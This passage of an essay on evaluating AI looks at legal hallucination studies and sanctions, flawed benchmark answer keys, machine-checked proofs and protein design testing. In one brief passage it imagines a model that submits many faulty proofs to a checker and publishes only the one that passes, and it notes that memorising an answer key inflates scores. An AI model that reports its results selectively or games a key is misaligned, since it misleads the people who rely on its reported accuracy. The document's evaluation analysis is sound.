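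Even a reliable percentile would be limited evidence of legal skill. The exam covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's job, and the score may have been raised by exam questions in the training data.

An exam mark also doesn't show whether the laws and precedents cited in an essay exist. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its essays. When o3 had no examples to follow, 236 of its 681 mentions (34.7%) were hallucinations. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for statutes.

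### Testing tools that look up the law

Legal publishers sell tools that are supposed to prevent this. They search a database for relevant documents and give them to an LLM, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its tools avoided hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools, and the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies published the work in 2025. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't select questions the tools got wrong:

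- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation;
- 70 questions about a particular place or time, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult;
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as one about theft charges against a pedestrian for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

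The researchers graded both the answer and its support. Their own illustration asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in Obergefell v. Hodges:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing Obergefell | Accurate |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| The tool declines to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
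| No | Hallucinated |

The fourth response would earn full marks on a test that checked only the answer. To check consistency, another grader independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time (kappa 0.77).

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
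| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. GPT-4, used without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools.

Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers (350 words on average, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI), which left more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long with the same risk of error per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length may therefore explain some of Westlaw's higher rate, but probably less than half of the difference.

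### Real cases that do not support the claim

The commercial tools more often misdescribed real cases than invented them, although invented cases are the best-known legal hallucinations. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the court had held. In a dispute about the online game Second Life, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching vehicles as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

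Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, so it often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them, an error that better search would not correct.

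The vendors could defend their claims by defining hallucination more narrowly. After the test, LexisNexis said that it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. This is true if it means only that the links lead to real documents, but a tool that cited the school segregation case Brown v. Board of Education in response to every question would also meet that standard. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US case in which a lawyer justified relying on Lexis+ AI by quoting the company's assurance, and was later fined $3,500.

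Other objections are stronger. Magesh and colleagues accept that the rates may be higher than in everyday use because the questions were deliberately challenging. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. The researchers asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to the Westlaw tool, but the company granted it only after they published their first results. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test.

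### Have the error rates fallen?

The study covered products from spring 2024, so beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading it with caution. Newer tools still produce errors. In April 2026, in United States v. Farris, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. These incidents don't show how often the tools err. To find out whether the tools have improved, researchers would have to give the current versions the same 202 questions and grade the answers the same way.

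For general-purpose models, *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, so the study does not show how often the latest ones invent cases.

Court records suggest that reliance on hallucinated material in legal filings has recently declined. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the collection had reached 2,334 cases by late November. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far and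 was on pace for about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

That explanation is plausible, especially if more lawyers are using AI. But lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully after so many penalties, and Charlotin may still find more cases from recent months. The collection also omits errors that nobody noticed. If tools now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of known errors could fall faster than the total number of errors.

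### From the error to the penalty

In Mata v. Avianca, a man sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, his lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

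In the later case LeTennier, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer told the court 90% of the citations were accurate. This figure is an agreement score, and it did not persuade the court. The lawyer had to pay $5,000 for continuing to cite fake cases after learning of the problem.

Courts can also penalize lawyers for misdescribing real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

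Some penalties are much larger. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A hallucination rate does not measure these penalties.

### Why a correct result is not enough

Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite their invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A test that scored only the outcome would count their filings as successes, even though the opposing side and the court had to spend time and money looking for cases that did not exist.

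In many legal systems, judges too must give reasons for their decisions, so that the losing party can see whether there are grounds for appeal and a higher court can look for mistakes. In the English case Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies, the trial judge preferred one side's expert evidence without explaining why. Nobody could tell whether he had chosen the right expert, so the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial without having to decide that question.

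A judgment is supposed to show that the law supports the result, and a reader can check that without knowing how the judge reached it. So legal reasons, unlike the keywords that models gave for their news ratings, do not have to show what caused the verdict. A reader can check an LLM's legal argument in the same way, even if the model reached its conclusion by other means. But a sound argument can still hide a person's or a model's bias if they would have argued just as soundly for the other side had the parties been different.

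*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes basing evaluation on this check. The tester would ask whether the cited authority supports each important claim in the relevant court, place and time. Neither a real citation nor a correct conclusion would be enough.

The correct answer to a legal question can change. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI with a question about gun purchases by people under domestic-violence restraining orders in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The tool said that the law could prohibit such purchases, but it cited an article reporting that the region's appeals court had found a federal ban of this kind unconstitutional. The researchers therefore graded the response as a hallucination. That June, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision, which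 made the tool's conclusion correct, although the article it had cited still did not support it.

Some legal questions have no settled answer for a model to match. Federal appeals courts sometimes interpret the same law differently for years, and when the Supreme Court decides the question, several of the nine justices may dissent. If the answer key contains only the majority's view, a model that argues for the dissent as well as the justices who wrote it will score zero. A better test would measure whether the model recognises that the question is open and can make a well-supported case for each side.

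The model must also identify when a legal question is settled. An answer from Lexis+ AI described the Eleventh Circuit as undecided on what employees must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim, and it listed conflicting decisions. This sounded suitably cautious, but one of those decisions was the circuit's own recent ruling, which settled the question, and the others were older decisions by lower courts.

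### The case for judging by outcomes

A defender of automated decisions could reply that fair results matter more to the parties than well-written explanations. Juries in England and the United States usually give no reasons. Judges do, but giving reasons does not ensure that they decide similar cases alike. In a 1974 study, 50 US federal judges sentenced the same defendants from identical reports. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Each judge could probably have written a respectable justification. A system that treated similar cases alike and made fewer mistakes might cause less injustice, even if its explanations were poor. It could also decide claims worth less than a lawyer's fee.

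This argument is strongest when someone can check the result independently. If a passenger claims compensation for a late flight, for example, airport records show when the plane landed. On an open legal question, a tester can score the system only against judges' decisions, and people wanted to replace judges because those decisions were inconsistent. The system could also be consistently wrong.

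High average accuracy also does little to help someone who has received a wrong decision. If a system is right 95% of the time, one decision in 20 is wrong, and the losing party needs some way to show that theirs is wrong. A right to a fresh hearing before a judge would provide this while leaving most cases to the system, but the judge would still have to give reasons.

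## Science and mathematics: faulty answer keys and answers no one had

Scientists, unlike judges, can often test an answer against something other than another person's opinion. But people write the answer keys for science benchmarks, and they make mistakes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

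### An audit of the answer key

FutureHouse used its search agent Crow and independent specialists to audit the exam's 321 text-only questions in the two subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The peer-reviewed papers may also be wrong, so some of the contradicted answers may be correct.

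The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, made this worse by keeping only questions that leading models had failed. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

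Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and a filter removes any question for which a model gives the official answer. If the models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain, unless a model makes the same mistake as the question's writer. If none does, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 34%.

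The exam's makers responded in September 2025 with their own check. Their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The second figure is close to FutureHouse's, so the two sides differ partly over how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

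### What a faulty key does to scores

If 29% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is right on every question scores 71%. More generally,

score = 0.71 × a + 0.29 × c

where a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions and c is how often it gives the official wrong answer on the others.

| Imaginary model | a | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every question | 100% | 0% | 71% |
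| Right on 80% of each kind | 80% | 0% | 57% |
| Weaker, but shares half the key's errors | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Has memorised the key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model can score above 71% only by repeating the key's errors, either because its training data included the key or because it learned the same misconceptions as the question writers. The second and third models get the same score, although the second has far more knowledge. The audited questions make up only 13% of the exam, so if every other answer in the key were correct, a model that answered every question correctly would lose less than four points overall.

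However, some of the other answers were faulty. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong official answers.

The team reports results for seven models on the text-only questions. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on the whole exam and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had changed. Comparing the two gains suggests that the changed questions made up about a quarter of the exam. On those questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from the faulty key. The models' overall ranking hardly changed, which shows that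 scores from a faulty key can badly misstate how much models know and still rank them in roughly the right order.

GPT-5.2 did better on the corrected questions than on the whole corrected exam (52% against 43%), as did the other six models. One likely reason is that the selection rule could admit a question that wasn't hard if its official answer was wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used leading models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct, so the human experts who made the final decisions may have leaned towards answers that models tend to give. To check, new experts could solve a sample of the corrected questions without seeing any model's answer.

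Even a corrected answer can be open to argument. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task is to say how often the second model accepts a drafted token if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips can produce slightly different numbers when drafting and when checking. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might still defend the original.

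### From final answers to proofs

Many mathematics contests also use a key of final answers, which a solver can match through bad reasoning. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the disc into 2 regions for two points, 4 for three and 8 for four, provided no three lines cross at the same spot inside. A solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling will correctly answer 16 for five points, but six points give 31, not 32. A grader who reads the five-point argument will notice the unproved assumption, but a program that compares final answers will mark the answer correct.

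*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested whether models that did well on contests of this kind could also write proofs. Eleven leading reasoning models attempted the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, and the best model earned only about a quarter of the marks.

That result, which first appeared in March 2025, was soon out of date. In July, an advanced version of Google's Gemini officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders also mark written proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites the Gemini result.

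Longer proofs remained a problem for another year. In July 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The next month, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check. Anthropic reports that this took just under two weeks and about six billion tokens of output. The agents followed Andrew Wiles's published argument rather than discovering a new proof, but the computer would not accept plausible-sounding text in place of a missing step.

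### Results that no person had

By then, AI systems were also settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and says that a certain kind of polynomial map must be reversible. They found one that is not, and The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) points out that one valid counterexample is enough. Checking it requires no answer key, because anyone with algebra software can confirm that the map is of the right kind and sends two different points to the same place.

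Most results are harder to check. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a flat slice through the origin that the operator never moves points out of. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. An operator is bounded if it can stretch things only by a limited factor, and a subspace is closed if it includes every point that its own points approach as a limit. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space.

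On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. Confirming it requires a proof that no subspace works, because there are infinitely many to check.

### What a proof checker establishes

Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, the author writes out the theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier results or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. If a step is missing, the check fails, however convincing the surrounding text is.

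The kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. That leaves several ways for a "checked" proof to mislead people, which Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) went through:

| What could be wrong | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| The author has skipped a step with a placeholder | No placeholders |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms, across 55,855 definitions and results |
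| The checking program has a bug | Three separately written checkers accepted the proof |
| The formal statement differs from the famous problem | Every definition matched the original problem |

A bug in the checking program can let a false proof pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The invariant subspace proof uses version 4.34.1, which includes the fix, and the same bug is unlikely to be in three checkers written separately.

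Differences between the formal statement and the original problem are harder to rule out, because no program can check which problem mathematicians had in mind. Leaving out the word "closed" would reverse the answer, since every operator of this kind has an invariant subspace if the subspace need not be closed. When the auditors deleted that condition, the proof stopped working, as it should, but a person still had to know that the condition mattered.

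The problem had no accepted answer, but two preprints from 2023 argued that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace. One was by Per Enflo, who had earlier built a counterexample for a broader class of spaces. A benchmark maker who took the answer from these preprints would have marked Claude's result wrong.

This is much stronger evidence than a match with an answer key. The model could not have copied the answer, and a lucky guess would not have come with a valid proof. It also counts against the view that LLMs, like Block's machine, can only retrieve what somebody else thought of. But we learn little from a checked proof about how well a model judges its own uncertainty. An overconfident model could send Lean a thousand faulty proofs along with a valid one, and publish only the one that passed. To measure its judgment, a tester would need to see all the attempts and ask the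 model beforehand how likely each was to pass.

A checker also doesn't test whether the model can use the proof's ideas elsewhere. Buzzard told Fortune that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. A tester could ask the model, for example, where its counterexample's construction fails if someone tries to make the operator compact. It must fail somewhere, because mathematicians have known since the 1950s that compact operators, which behave almost like finite grids of numbers, always have closed invariant subspaces. A model that understood its counterexample should be able to identify the exact step, even if it had never seen the question discussed.

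### Whose understanding?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published their statement on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier.

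The medallists' argument is about construct validity. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The sign was reliable because people could rarely solve such problems without finding new ideas and explaining them to others. AI systems may produce solutions without doing either, just as a model may define a concept correctly without being able to apply it.

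But the medallists are chiefly concerned with what mathematicians understand, not with whether the models understand anything. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, who expressed the same idea in 1994 when he wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding". A machine's proof might give mathematicians a useful idea or teach them nothing, whether or not the machine understands it. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic, so nobody will learn much by reading it all the way through. The invariant subspace proof has fewer than 4,000 lines, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of it within days.

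In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so relying on machine-checked ones would be nothing new. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for their number of papers. On that view, paper counts were already a poor proxy, and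 AI has exposed this. None of these respondents disputes that someone can know a theorem is true without understanding why, and the distinction between solving and understanding requires only that.

### When an experiment is the check

A proof checker can't determine whether a new protein will work, because nobody has a complete set of axioms for biology. Someone has to make the protein and test it. A computer can predict how the protein will behave, but OpenAI warns that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value", since it's unclear whether better results carry over to the real world.

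Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to five targets, and laboratory tests show that 11% of the designs do.

As an exam mark, 11% would be dreadful. In protein design, it can be useful, since a researcher may need only one protein that works. If each design has an independent 11% chance, the probability that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − 0.89^n

which is 69% for ten designs, 90% for twenty and 95% for 26. In practice some targets are harder than others, so a researcher with a difficult target might test far more designs and find nothing.

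To judge how good the model is at designing proteins that bind, researchers would have to compare its hit rate with that of specialised software or human experts on the same five targets. Even if a design binds, that wouldn't show that the model understood why the design works. Better evidence would come from asking the model to predict which small changes to a successful protein would stop it binding, and then making and testing those versions in the laboratory.

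Experiments can give wrong results too. A protein may stick to many things besides its target and look like a success, or a good design may fail because the lab cells did not produce it properly. Researchers can repeat the experiment or measure binding in another way, which nobody can do with an answer key that lists only answers.

The two kinds of mistake have different costs in each field:

| Field | Accepting a wrong answer | Rejecting a right answer |
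|---|---|---|
| Science exam | Rewards a model for repeating the question writer's mistake | Makes a knowledgeable model look ignorant or overconfident |
| Mathematics | Other mathematicians may build on a false theorem | Delays a true theorem until someone fills the gaps |
| Protein design | Wastes a laboratory test, or much more if the error lasts until a clinical trial | May leave a useful protein undiscovered |

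Mathematicians have good reason to accept a checker that rejects incomplete proofs. An author can repair a rejected proof and resubmit it, but a false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything that depends on it. Biologists screening protein designs have reason to be more lenient. If a protein that binds is worth 100 times the cost of a laboratory test, it makes sense to test any design with more than a 1% chance of binding. They need far stronger evidence before anyone gives the protein to a patient.
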